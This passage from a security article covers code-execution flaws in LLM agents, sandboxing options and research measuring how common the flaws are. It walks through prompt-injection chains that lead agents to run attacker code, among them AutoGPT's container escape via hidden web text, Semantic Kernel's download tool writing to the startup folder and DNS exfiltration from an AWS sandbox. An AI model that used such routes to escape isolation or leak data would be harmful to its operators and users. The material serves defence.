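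NVD describes the bypass only for the table agent, but the same code change added protection to both agents, so `dataframe_calc` was probably exposed as well. Anyone using either agent should upgrade.

### Passing the value as data

For a city name, the application does not need `eval` at all. The developer can write the comparison once, as ordinary code, and give it the city as a variable:

```python
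def hotels_in(hotels, city):
    return [h for h in hotels if h["city"] == city]

hotels_in(hotels, "L'Aquila")
hotels_in(hotels, "' or 6 * 7 or '")    # []
```

Python parses the comparison when it loads the developer's file, before any request arrives. It never parses the contents of `city`, so quotation marks in the value can't change what the comparison means. Databases offer the same protection through parameterized queries, in which the application sends the query and the values separately.

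An agent may also need to choose the field and the type of comparison. Both can come from fixed lists:

```python
import operator

FIELDS = {"city", "price"}
TESTS = {"==": operator.eq, "<": operator.lt}

def select(hotels, field, test, value):
    if field not in FIELDS or test not in TESTS:
        raise ValueError("unknown field or test")
    return [h for h in hotels if TESTS[test](h[field], value)]

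select(hotels, "price", "<", 200)
```

Checking the field matters as much as handling the value. In Spring AI's SimpleVectorStore, the attacker's code arrived in the filter's key, which names the field.

Databricks' *AI Search filtering guide* shows filters written as a Python dictionary, such as `{"price <": 200}`, for one type of search service and as a SQL-like string, such as `"price < 200"`, for another. A developer who builds the SQL-like string from a model's reply has to escape the value, as with any SQL query.

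Before version 1.34, Semantic Kernel also passed the field and value of a filter as data, in calls such as `equal_to("category", "AI")`. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Python Gets a Major Vector Store Upgrade* (2025) announced lambda filters as the replacement, in a release meant to make the framework simpler and more powerful. A lambda that a developer writes by hand is harmless and easy to read. The danger arose when Semantic Kernel began to write lambdas itself and insert values from the model into them. Vulnerability databases list every version before 1.39.4 as affected, but those before 1.34 probably did not have this flaw.

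Semantic Kernel probably wrote the filter as text because it has to translate filters into the query languages of many databases, which is easier with source text than with a finished function. An in-memory store doesn't need that translation. Semantic Kernel's search options also accept a Python function, and developers can replace the function that builds the default filter.

Microsoft (2026) announced in September that it had brought the Python vector stores into its newer Microsoft Agent Framework, building on the existing work "rather than starting over". Developers who switch should check how the new framework evaluates filters before they let a model supply the values.

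Passing values as data does not stop an injected instruction from making the agent search for the wrong city. It also doesn't work for Langroid's `dataframe_calc`, which holds a calculation rather than a value. For that field, Langroid could accept a small language like the one described earlier. If users need calculations that such a language can't express, the application has to run the model's code where it can do little harm.

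## Running generated code in a container, a browser or another machine

Developers who isolate generated code assume that any of it may be hostile. They run every program where it can reach little of value, rather than trying to recognize the dangerous ones. NVIDIA's red team considers isolation essential for code from a model.

The operating system, a virtual machine or a browser enforces the limits, and Python code can't change them. To get past them, an attacker needs either a flaw in that outer layer or a gap in its setup. AutoGPT, Semantic Kernel and CrewAI all had gaps in their setup.

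### Limits enforced by the kernel

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. On Linux, seccomp can block chosen kinds of system call, and Landlock can limit which folders a process can use and which network ports it can connect to. If the café's program had access only to the sales table and Python's libraries, the kernel would block it from opening any other file, however the code disguised the file's name.

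*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two features in a tool that needs no administrator rights. It requires Linux 6.12 or later, and the developer has to list every folder a program needs, including those for temporary files. The tool passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, such as refusing a connection to an unlisted address. The checks show that the rules work as written, but none was a determined attempt to escape.

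The confined program still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to protect against such flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine when hostile code from several customers runs on the same computer.

A simpler measure is to run generated code under a separate account with few permissions. The code can't then read the application account's private files, but it can still read anything open to every account on the machine.

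### Containers and gVisor

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, network and running programs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Docker the most common way to isolate an agent's code. The application starts a new container from an image (a packaged file system with Python and its libraries), runs the program and destroys the container.

Somebody has to keep the container image up to date. The application also needs a way to start containers, and in Docker's standard setup, any account that can start containers can take control of the host. It is safer to give that power to a small separate service than to the web application.

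Containers share the host's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let code escape. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel intercepts the container's system calls, so hostile code normally has to compromise gVisor before it can attack the host's kernel.

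This extra step slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports that it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent more overhead to sequential file reads. Neither matters much compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to reply. Some software also behaves differently under gVisor because it depends on details of the real kernel.

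### Small virtual machines and hosted sandboxes

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features isolate it from the host. Firecracker creates minimal virtual machines, called microVMs, that start quickly enough to use one per job. An attacker who takes over the microVM's kernel still has to find a flaw in Firecracker or the host's virtualization to escape. The developer has to maintain another kernel and disk image, and needs a host that supports virtualization.

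Companies such as E2B, Modal and Daytona run generated code as a service. With E2B, the application sends the program over the internet to E2B, which runs it in a Firecracker microVM and returns the output. An attacker who escaped the microVM would be on E2B's machine instead of the application's server. The developer has to pay for the service and send customers' data to another company.

### Python in the user's browser

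Pyodide is a version of Python that runs in a web browser, inside WebAssembly's restricted environment. The server can send the model's program to the user's browser instead of running it. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* points out that this reduces the server's workload and confines any damage to one user's browser. Access keys and other customers' files stay on the server, where the program can't reach them.

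The browser has to download Pyodide and the libraries, and the table must fit in the browser's memory. Many Python packages work in Pyodide, including many with compiled C code, but others may not.

An attacker who types a malicious question mostly attacks their own browser. Indirect injection is more serious because the supplier's note would cause code to run in the café owner's browser. Pyodide can call the page's JavaScript, so the code might read the page or send requests to the application as the logged-in owner. Running Pyodide in a separate frame that can't access the page or the owner's login removes most of that risk.

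### Pyodide without a browser

Some products run Pyodide on a server, inside a JavaScript runtime such as Node.js. This removes the main protection, which is the browser around the code. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, researchers from Cyera described escapes from seven such products, including the workflow tool n8n, the spreadsheet Grist, smolagents and LangChain's own sandbox package.

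Cyera's *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (2026) traces all seven to the same gap. The products blocked certain Python imports but overlooked `ctypes`, a module for calling C functions. Programs could combine it with functions left over from Pyodide's build tools to reach the JavaScript runtime. WebAssembly protects its own memory but doesn't stop a program from calling any function the surrounding software makes available.

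That surrounding software determined what the attacker gained. Node.js can give a program access to files, environment variables and other programs, whereas Deno, another runtime, can withhold each of these. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports severity scores from 8.3 to 9.9 for the four resulting CVEs. The highest was for n8n, where an escape could expose the credentials of every connected service. n8n's developers moved Python into a separate runner. Maintainers of some of the other products replied that isolation was the deployer's job, as LangChain had argued about PALChain.

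Terrarium, a tool from the AI company Cohere for running generated code, was among the seven and had already had an earlier escape. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), a program could start from a harmless JavaScript object and follow its inherited links to Node.js, much as Python code can get from the number 5 to `object`. The attacker became root, but only inside the container running Terrarium. Cohere fixed this flaw in version 1.0.1, then archived the project with no further patches planned.

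### Start-up time comes mostly from the libraries

Developers often give speed as a reason to avoid isolation. The first four times in this table come from Wang and Zheng, and E2B's from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*:

| Method | What enforces the limits | Time to start | What hostile code can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | The host's kernel | About 6 ms | Files and connections the rules allow |
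| Docker | The host's kernel | About 300 ms | The container's contents and network |
| gVisor | A second kernel, in software | About 200 ms | The container's contents and network |
| Firecracker | The processor and Firecracker | About 100 ms | The microVM's contents and network |
| E2B | Firecracker, on E2B's machines | Under 200 ms | Data the application sent, and the sandbox's network |
| Pyodide in a browser | The browser | Depends on downloads | The page and the user's login, unless separated |

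Wang and Zheng describe benchmarks only for Sandlock, which Wang's company develops, and for Docker, so the gVisor and Firecracker figures are rougher. Even so, each method adds less time than a typical model reply takes.

Loading libraries takes much longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose image included pandas and two machine learning libraries. When the server had to fetch the image first, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with those libraries. Importing any one of the libraries from a local disk took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even after Python had compiled it in advance.

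A snapshot, a copy of a sandbox's memory saved after the imports, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Storing one for every combination of libraries would take hundreds of gigabytes, so Sivaraman and colleagues chose 33 that together covered most requests. Across 1,535 test programs, a gVisor sandbox took about 17 seconds on average to become ready when it installed libraries on demand, 5 seconds with one large shared image, and 0.8 seconds with the snapshots. For programs unlike those used to choose the snapshots, the average with snapshots rose to 1.9 seconds.

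A single snapshot, or a sandbox that starts before the question arrives, could be enough for an application like the café's, which always needs pandas and perhaps a charting library.

### AutoGPT's writable settings file

AutoGPT is an agent that breaks a goal into steps and can write and run Python to complete them. In Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023), researchers had AutoGPT visit a web page containing text too small for people to see. The text led GPT-4 to write and run the researchers' program. After they refined the wording for about a day, the attack worked more than 90 percent of the time.

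When AutoGPT ran in Docker, the researchers' program also ran inside the container. Docker read the container's settings from a file called `docker-compose.yml`, and AutoGPT's settings left that file writable from inside the container. The program could therefore edit the file to give the next container access to the host's entire disk, and then shut AutoGPT down. When the user restarted AutoGPT, the attacker gained control of the host.

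This vulnerability, CVE-2023-37273, affected people who built AutoGPT from its source folder, which was not the method in the official instructions. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* lists version 0.4.3 as the fix. The attack did not require a flaw in Docker, and leaving the file out of the container or making it read-only would have stopped it.

People who installed AutoGPT without Docker were at first better protected than those who installed it with Docker, because AutoGPT ran its generated Python in a separate, clean container that held neither the OpenAI key nor any files outside its workspace. Versions 0.4.1 and 0.4.2 removed this protection because they let the model choose a file name for each program and didn't check it properly. AutoGPT saved the program on the host before running it in the container, so saving it under a carefully chosen name could overwrite AutoGPT's own source code.

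### Semantic Kernel's download tool

Semantic Kernel had a similar problem with a hosted sandbox. Its `SessionsPythonPlugin` runs generated Python in isolated sessions on Microsoft Azure. Two helper functions on the application's host move files into and out of those sessions.

In the .NET version, a developer had mistakenly added a label to the download function, `DownloadFileAsync`, that offered it to the model as a tool. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location. Microsoft describes an attack in three steps:

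1. An injected instruction gets the model to run code in the sandbox that creates a script there.
2. A second instruction gets the model to call the download tool, which saves the script in the host's Windows startup folder.
3. Windows runs the script the next time somebody signs in.

The sandbox kept the code it ran confined throughout, but the host's own function moved the script out of the sandbox. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of failure in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. Every component works correctly, but the code connecting them bypasses the protection.

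Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2026-25592 and fixed it in version 1.71.0 of the .NET kit. Removing the label was enough to stop the attack, because the model could no longer call the function. Microsoft also added a check that restricts downloads to permitted folders, for developers who call the function themselves. In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy a private key into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar protection there, but developers have to turn it on.

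A program's result can also be used to attack the host. Sivaraman and colleagues send functions to their sandboxes with cloudpickle, which builds on Python's pickle format, and the client turns each reply back into Python objects. If the reply uses the same format, a hostile program could return a result that runs code on the client when the client loads it. Returning results as plain text or JSON avoids this.

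### What CrewAI did when Docker was missing

CrewAI is a framework for agents that work together. Its Code Interpreter Tool normally ran Python in a Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the tool switched to `SandboxPython`, which ran the code in the tool's own process and blocked a list of modules. The list omitted `ctypes`, so a program could call C functions directly and escape. Cyera's researchers later used the same module against Pyodide.

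CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) assigns CVE-2026-2275 to this escape and CVE-2026-2287 to the fallback, which it describes as a failure to check properly that Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked before every execution and that its documentation described the fallback. But it accepted that the tool switched without notifying users, who might expect Docker's protection to last throughout a deployment.

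The developer's settings didn't change when this happened. An application could pass a security review with Docker running, then lose its isolation months later because Docker had crashed or a new server didn't have it, and answers would keep arriving as usual. A safer tool fails closed, meaning it refuses to run code without isolation, so the café owner would get an error and somebody would fix Docker.

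CrewAI first planned to extend the blocklist and consider an option to fail closed. By May 20, 2026, it had removed the tool and was recommending external sandboxes such as E2B and Daytona. This is the better fix, provided developers don't write their own fallback.

### Secrets, connections and other people's data

An attacker may not need to leave the sandbox if it already contains something valuable. In Terrarium, root access inside the container was enough to read the environment variables and to connect to databases and internal services on the same network.

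A program that averages cups of coffee needs no access keys, so the application shouldn't pass any to the sandbox. If generated code must call an outside service, the key can stay on the host. In *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), the code runs in a Firecracker microVM that contains only a placeholder for the key. A proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified part of a request, and only for approved sites. Hostile code can still use the service through the proxy, but it can't take the key elsewhere.

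Cloud permissions need the same care. Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs generated code in Firecracker microVMs and gives the code a role that determines which Amazon services it can use. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) found that the default role in Amazon's starter kit could read every file in the customer's S3 storage and every password in the customer's secrets service, whereas the café's application would need to read only one file.

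BeyondTrust also found a way to get that data out. Amazon had advertised the interpreter's sandbox mode as having "complete isolation with no external access", but it allowed DNS lookups, which translate website names into network addresses. A program can put stolen data into the name it looks up, and the lookup reaches the server responsible for that name, which the attacker may control. The replies can carry commands back. BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025. Amazon released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published the details.

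Ghosh's microVM has no network card, so code inside it can't make DNS lookups. The host looks up approved names and refuses private addresses and the address where cloud servers get their credentials. This limits where the code can connect but not what it sends, so an approved site that forwards requests could still pass data on.

Data can leak between users if a sandbox outlives one person's session. Code injected through one customer's spreadsheet could still be there when the next customer's table is loaded. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore recommends a new sandbox for every session. Each new sandbox can still be a fresh copy of a snapshot, provided the snapshot contains libraries and no customer data.

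For the café, a Docker command could combine most of these limits:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/cafe,dst=/job,readonly \
  analysis python /job/program.py
```

| Risk | Settings that address it |
|---|---|
| Stolen keys | No `--env` option, since Docker doesn't copy the host's environment variables by default |
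| Connections to other machines | `--network none`, which also prevents DNS lookups |
| Another customer's data | A `--mount` folder that holds only this program and table, and `--rm`, which deletes the container afterward |
| Changes to files the host will use later | `readonly` on the mounted folder, and `--read-only` for the rest of the container |
| Root's powers inside the container | `--user`, `--cap-drop ALL` and `no-new-privileges` |
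| Exhausting the server | `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` |

None of these settings stops a program that waits forever, so the application also has to end the container after a fixed time. Data can still leave the container through the program's output. In the café's application, the output goes only to the owner, but an agent that can also send email might forward it if the output contains further instructions for the model.

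## How common the flaw is in frameworks and deployed applications

Three research teams have measured how often a model's output reaches a dangerous function, but they chose their samples differently, counted different things and required different proof. One team ran its own commands on 31 percent of the applications it tested. Another found vulnerabilities in 70 percent of the agents it tested, and the third found suspicious paths in 1.6 percent of the code repositories it scanned.

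### LLMSmith and the 11 frameworks

Liu, Deng and colleagues built LLMSmith, the tool that traced LangChain's dataframe agents backward from `exec`, and ran it on 11 Python frameworks, including LangChain, LlamaIndex, PandasAI, Vanna and AutoGPT. In about 44 seconds, it found 51 call chains from functions intended for developers to functions that can execute code. PyCG, a general tool for mapping calls in Python, found 13 and timed out on four of the frameworks.

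LLMSmith is fast because it traces function calls without tracking the data passed between them. A call chain therefore shows that one function can lead to another, but not that an attacker's text can reach the last function. For this reason, the researchers checked every chain by hand and tried to exploit it.

They give two false-positive rates for the same 51 chains, which seem to answer different questions:

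```
Chains that LLMSmith extracted wrongly:      1 / 51 =  2.0%
Chains that could not run arbitrary code:    7 / 51 = 13.7%
```

The wrong chain apparently came from two functions with the same name. Most of the seven were real sequences of calls that an attacker could not exploit. In some, the attacker could not control the text that reached the sink. In others, the framework had a working defense, such as the Docker container in which AutoGPT ran its code.

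The remaining chains led to 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. AutoGPT was the only framework in which the researchers found no vulnerabilities.

These 20 vulnerabilities represent fewer than 20 separate mistakes. LangChain's three dataframe constructors count as three, although they share one CVE, and a bypass of LlamaIndex's fix counts separately from the original flaw. The tool also missed some paths, following only six of the eight indirect calls that the researchers knew about.

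### Attacking 51 live applications

A flaw in a framework matters only if an application exposes it, so Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for such applications on the web. They searched GitHub for code that called any of six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI. They found 453 repositories, whose descriptions and README files contained 2,398 web addresses. Filters reduced these to 157, of which 65 hosted an application. They then discarded applications that did not work, required an invitation or did not use a vulnerable function, which left 24.

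They also wanted applications whose source code was not public. They could not check which functions the developers of these had used, so they searched two directories of AI products, and social networks, for descriptions with terms such as "csv" and "data analysis". They collected 136 applications and could test 27 of them.

Each test began with a simple sum and the questions described earlier that reveal whether code has really run. The researchers then tried a system command, a connection to an outside machine and finally a remote shell:

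| Stage reached | Applications, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Passed the test for running code | 20 |
| Ran the researchers' commands | 16 |
| Connected to an outside machine | 16 |
| Gave the researchers a remote shell | 14 |
| Gave them root access | 4 |

Seven of the 16 vulnerable applications ran the commands after a plain request. Another seven needed more persuasive wording, and two needed code that could escape a filter.

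The results differed sharply between the two groups:

| Outcome | Source available (24) | Source unavailable (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed remote code execution | 13 | 3 |
| Allowed only SQL injection | 1 | 0 |
| Crashed or malfunctioned | 7 | 6 |
| Could not run code | 1 | 9 |
| Restricted what users could ask | 1 | 2 |
| Ran the code in the user's browser | 0 | 2 |
| Failed for other or unknown reasons | 1 | 5 |

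The researchers exploited 14 of the 24 applications with public source code and 3 of the 27 without it. They attribute the difference to access to the code, which lets an attacker see whether a flaw exists and how to get past any checks.

That probably helped, but how the researchers chose the applications must explain much of the gap. Every application in the first group called a function they already knew to be vulnerable. Those in the second group only sounded as if they might, and a third of them could not run code at all. The gap narrows but remains if we leave out the applications that malfunctioned or could not run code. The researchers achieved remote code execution on 13 of the remaining 16 in the first group and 3 of the remaining 12 in the second.

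The overall figure of 31 percent also includes the 13 applications that malfunctioned, and a malfunction is not evidence of how secure an application is. An application like the café's certainly runs generated code, so it is better compared with the 20 applications that passed the test for running code. The researchers took control of 16 of those. Twenty is a small sample, and the study is more than two years old, so current models might refuse some of the requests that worked then.

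### AgentFuzz and prompts that evolve

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran each agent and watched whether a prompt could reach a sink. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that tests software with many automatically generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers often change bytes at random, which is of little use here because an agent's model has to understand the prompt and choose the right tool. AgentFuzz writes and revises its prompts in plain language instead:

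1. It finds the agent's sinks and traces the calls that lead to each one.
2. It gives the names of those classes and functions to a model, which writes a suitable prompt. For a calculator that uses `eval`, the prompt might ask the agent to calculate `3 * (4 + 5)`.
3. It runs the prompt and records which functions the agent calls.
4. It scores the prompts tried so far, selects the best and revises it.
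5. Once a prompt reaches the sink, it inserts a harmless test such as `print(1)` and checks whether the test arrives there.

The score decides where the tool spends its time:

```
F = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 / x) − P
P = 0.2 × (times the prompt was selected)
  + 0.1 × (times its call chain was selected)
```

*S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions the agent called match the target in meaning. *x* is the distance from those functions to the sink in the program's code. *P* is a penalty that stops the tool from revising the same prompt forever.

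In the agent described earlier, the permission-check tool passed part of its input to `eval`. A prompt that triggers the ordinary document search might get an *S* of 8. If the code shows no path from that search to the sink, 1/*x* is 0 and the score is 4.0. A prompt that triggers the permission check could get an *S* of 10 at a distance of 1, for a score of 5.5. If this second prompt still fails after five selections, the penalty reaches 1.5 and its score falls to 4.0, the same as the first prompt's.

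If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz has a model reword the prompt. If the agent chose the right tool but the code took the wrong branch, AgentFuzz works out what value the code requires. In the permission-check example, the input had to contain `source_doc`. AgentFuzz then looks for the longest stretch of text shared by the prompt and the input, and replaces that part of the prompt with the required value.

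### What AgentFuzz found and missed

Liu, Zhang and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, each with more than 1,000 GitHub stars. The agents contained 828 calls to sinks, and AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. It reported no false positives because it counted a flaw only after its test had reached the sink.

A harmless `print(1)` might get through where a harmful command would not, so the researchers replaced the tests with real attacks. All 34 flaws were exploitable. Exploiting 14 of them required persuasive wording, and exploiting five required bypassing a code filter. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

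AgentFuzz's results also cover SQL injection, server-side request forgery and template injection, in which an attacker's text runs as part of a page template. The share of agents that let an attacker run code through `eval` or `exec` could therefore be well below 70 percent.

A count of zero does not mean that an agent is safe. AgentFuzz found no vulnerabilities in PandasAI or Vanna, but both have recorded code execution flaws. The count may be zero because the researchers included only previously unknown flaws.

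To see what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers examined 83 of the sink calls it had not reported. In 78, users could not control the text that reached the sink, and in four, strict checks blocked the attack. The remaining call was a real vulnerability in the agent Devika, which stored text from one prompt and passed it to the sink only during a second interaction. AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time, so it could not find this vulnerability.

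One miss in 83 would suggest about ten misses across the roughly 800 unreported calls, but a single case is a poor basis for an estimate. The researchers also report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities, or 97 percent. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they built the list of 35 from what AgentFuzz and LLMSmith had found, so it excludes any flaws that both tools missed.

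On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found 10 real vulnerabilities and reported 332 false ones, a false-positive rate of 97 percent, compared with 2.0 or 13.7 percent in the frameworks. Many of the false reports involved text that users could not control, or checks that LLMSmith does not recognize. It also connected some functions wrongly because it matches them by name. The low rates from the framework study therefore do not apply to whole applications, where a call to a dangerous function often has nothing to do with the model.

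### TaintP2X and 4,772 repositories

Testing live agents takes time, and many projects are hard to install. *TaintP2X*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues presented in April 2026, instead scanned source code without running it. Its tool uses taint analysis, which marks untrusted data where it enters a program and traces whether it reaches a sink.

A call to a model normally breaks the trail, because no code in the program shows how the prompt becomes the reply. TaintP2X starts on the other side of that call and treats the reply itself as untrusted:

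```python
reply = ask_model(question)    # untrusted from here on
code = extract_code(reply)     # still untrusted
exec(code)                     # sink
```

For TaintP2X, He and colleagues compiled a list of 97 functions that call models. Developers often wrap such calls in their own functions, so TaintP2X uses a model, DeepSeek-V3, to recognize these wrappers. TaintP2X traces data forward from the models' replies and backward from 236 kinds of sink, and keeps the paths that meet.

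TaintP2X then uses DeepSeek-V3 to help discard unlikely cases. It drops a path if the prompt is fixed text that no user can change, or if the program adequately checks the reply before using it.

The researchers collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model client and a sensitive function, and scanned the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 of them:

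| What the model's reply could affect | Paths |
|---|---|
| Code or system commands | 74 |
| Files | 15 |
| Web requests sent by the server | 9 |
| Email | 2 |
| Database queries | 1 |

Of the 74 paths in the first row, 31 ended in `exec` and 19 in `eval`. Most of the others ran system commands.

One path was in AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI. A user describes a step in words, a model writes Python for it, and AnyNode runs the code after checking it against a blocklist. The list blocked `open` but not `io.FileIO`, which also opens files, and the researchers used it to create a file on the host. LangChain had made the same kind of mistake in PALChain in 2023.

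### How far to trust the 101 paths

He and colleagues sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven vulnerabilities. The researchers did not report their other findings because the project already warned about the problem, the impact was low, or the code was only a test or demonstration. Seven is a minimum, since a report may be correct even if the developer does not reply.

The 101 paths also probably include some that are not vulnerabilities. In a separate breakdown, the researchers classified 78 of the complete tool's findings as correct and 36 as false. They do not explain how these 114 findings relate to the 101 paths, but the breakdown suggests that about a third of the reports may be wrong. The tool sometimes misidentified an ordinary function as a model call, or missed a check that operates only when the program runs.

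TaintP2X also treats a function's parameters as user-controlled. This is a sensible precaution, but as a result, a path it reports may be in a program that people run only on their own computers, where no stranger can reach it.

To measure how many vulnerabilities the tool misses, He and colleagues tested it on 35 known ones. It found 27, or 77 percent, while LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found seven. The comparison puts AgentFuzz at a disadvantage because it could analyze only 12 of the 35 cases.

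The list also includes all four CVE identifiers for PALChain's original flaw and both identifiers for Vanna's chart flaw. TaintP2X found all six. Counting each flaw once would give 23 of 31, or 74 percent, so the duplicates make little difference. The tool missed LangChain's dataframe agents, probably because the agent calls its Python tool indirectly. LLMSmith has special rules for tracing such calls.

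### Why 31 percent and 1.6 percent do not conflict

| | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 51 live applications that used, or seemed to use, vulnerable functions | 20 popular agents with a web interface | 4,772 repositories with a model client and a sensitive function |
| What counts | An application | An agent with any of several types of flaw | A repository with any of several types of path |
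| Proof | The researchers' command ran on the server | A test reached the sink, and a manual attack then worked | The source code contained a path |
| Result | 16 (31%) | 14 (70%) | 75 (1.6%) |

The difference in the proof required cannot explain the results by itself. TaintP2X required the weakest proof, which should have given it the highest rate, but its rate is the lowest.

Its errors do not explain the gap either. If a third of its reports were wrong and it missed a quarter of the real cases, with both kinds of error spread evenly across repositories, the corrected rate would be about 1.4 percent.

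Most of the difference must come from the samples. Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for software that was likely to be vulnerable. A repository could enter the TaintP2X sample if it called a model and used a sensitive function, even if the two were unconnected. Python's ordinary function for opening files counts as sensitive, so a program that uses a model to summarize articles and separately reads a settings file could qualify.

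The TaintP2X sample may also leave out some of the applications that LLMSmith targeted. The dataframe agent's call to `exec` is inside LangChain, so the repository of an application that uses the agent may contain no sensitive function for the researchers' search to find.

Neither study estimates the share of all language-model applications that are vulnerable. The 1.6 percent figure suggests that most of the popular projects that contain both a model and a sensitive function do not connect the two directly. The 31 percent figure is closer to the risk among applications built to run generated code.

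In a fourth study, *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of Python files that call a model and kept the 62 that also contained a dangerous function. Three reviewers examined each file and judged 22 (35 percent) vulnerable. Seven of these involved code injection and five involved system commands. The reviewers asked what would happen if an attacker fully controlled a value in the prompt, but did not carry out any attacks. The rate is much higher than TaintP2X's, probably because a model call and a dangerous function are much more likely to be connected if they are in the same file than if they are only in the same repository.

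Xu and colleagues also tested the assumption that everything in a prompt can influence the reply. They paired each value inserted into a prompt with each dangerous function in the file, and found that the value could reach the function in 110 of 353 pairs. Assuming that every value does would therefore produce about two false alarms for each real case. *Sightline* (2026) raises the same problem, since a model may read part of a prompt without using it in its answer. But the value could reach the function in 52 of the 61 pairs where the model used it to write program code, as in applications like the café's.

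### Newer scans of agents

AgentFuzz tests single prompts, but an attack may need several steps. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code, five coding agents with more than 24,000 stars each. Its tool maps an agent's components, marks their weaknesses and defenses, and then looks for paths that lead from attacker-controlled text to a sensitive operation. Claude Opus 4.6 writes an attack for each path and spreads it over a conversation of up to five turns.

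The tool tried 70 paths and triggered 44 vulnerabilities, which security experts then checked. Lv and colleagues tested Langflow separately. The tool found 11 vulnerabilities there, and AgentFuzz found three.

These numbers are weak evidence of how common evaluated model output is. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have public CVE records, and six of those are classified as code injection. In most of the six, an attacker's text in a README file, a code comment or a tool's response changed the agent's instructions or the code it wrote. In one, MetaGPT ran code that the model had not written, by importing Python modules that an attacker had planted in its workspace. Lv and colleagues have not published details of the other 32.

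Their definition of a vulnerability is also broad. In their main example, Aider requested an internal web address that an attacker had put in a README file. The test conversation itself told Aider to fetch the address, and Aider asks its user to confirm before it fetches any address. Aider should still have checked the address, but an attacker would need more cooperation from the user than in the poisoned spreadsheet attack.

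Other researchers are extending these methods to more complicated systems. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for flaws that involve several of an agent's tools, and *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tests servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Newer models may have made some of the older flaws harder to exploit. Xu and colleagues reviewed the closed prompt-injection reports for OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and tried to reproduce them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked, and they attribute the failure of the rest to the models' safety training. The success rates for LLMSmith and AgentFuzz might therefore be lower today, even if the applications had not been fixed. The paths that TaintP2X found do not depend on the model, and an attacker who worded the prompt better could still use them.

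### Evidence of real attacks

Liu, Deng and colleagues ran commands on public applications, showing that these attacks are feasible outside a laboratory. They write that their results confirm "the existence, feasibility, and even prevalence of real-world attacks", but the researchers were the only attackers in the study, so it doesn't show how common attacks by others are.

None of these teams examined server logs or incident reports, so their work cannot show whether criminals have used evaluated model output to break into a server. CVE records cannot show this either, because a flaw can receive an identifier even if no one has exploited it. A careful attack, like the one through the poisoned spreadsheet, would also be hard to notice.

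Attacks on the same frameworks that bypass the model are a separate matter. Three of the 20 vulnerabilities that Liu, Deng and colleagues list do not need a prompt:

| Framework and function | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|
| LangChain, `load_prompt` | A prompt file that LangChain evaluates as it loads |
| Langflow, `load_from_json` | A file that causes Langflow to run code as it loads |
| Langflow, `api/v1/validate/code` | A web request that contains code |

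Attackers have exploited CVE-2025-3248, a later vulnerability in the same Langflow function, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. But the attacker sends Python straight to the server, so a model that refused every harmful request would not have stopped the attack.

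## Severity and repair of the recorded vulnerabilities

Vulnerability databases have no field for whether an attack goes through a model, so someone has to read and sort the records to measure how severe the vulnerabilities that involve a model are, or how well they get repaired. In May 2026, Ma and colleagues started with 2,888 records of vulnerabilities in AI software and found 41 that an attacker can exploit only through a model. These 41 form the core of their dataset, LiLCVE, named after the term "LLM-in-the-loop".

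For comparison, the dataset also has 75 vulnerabilities in the same kind of software that do not depend on a model. The Langflow function that runs any Python sent to it in a web request is a flaw of this kind.

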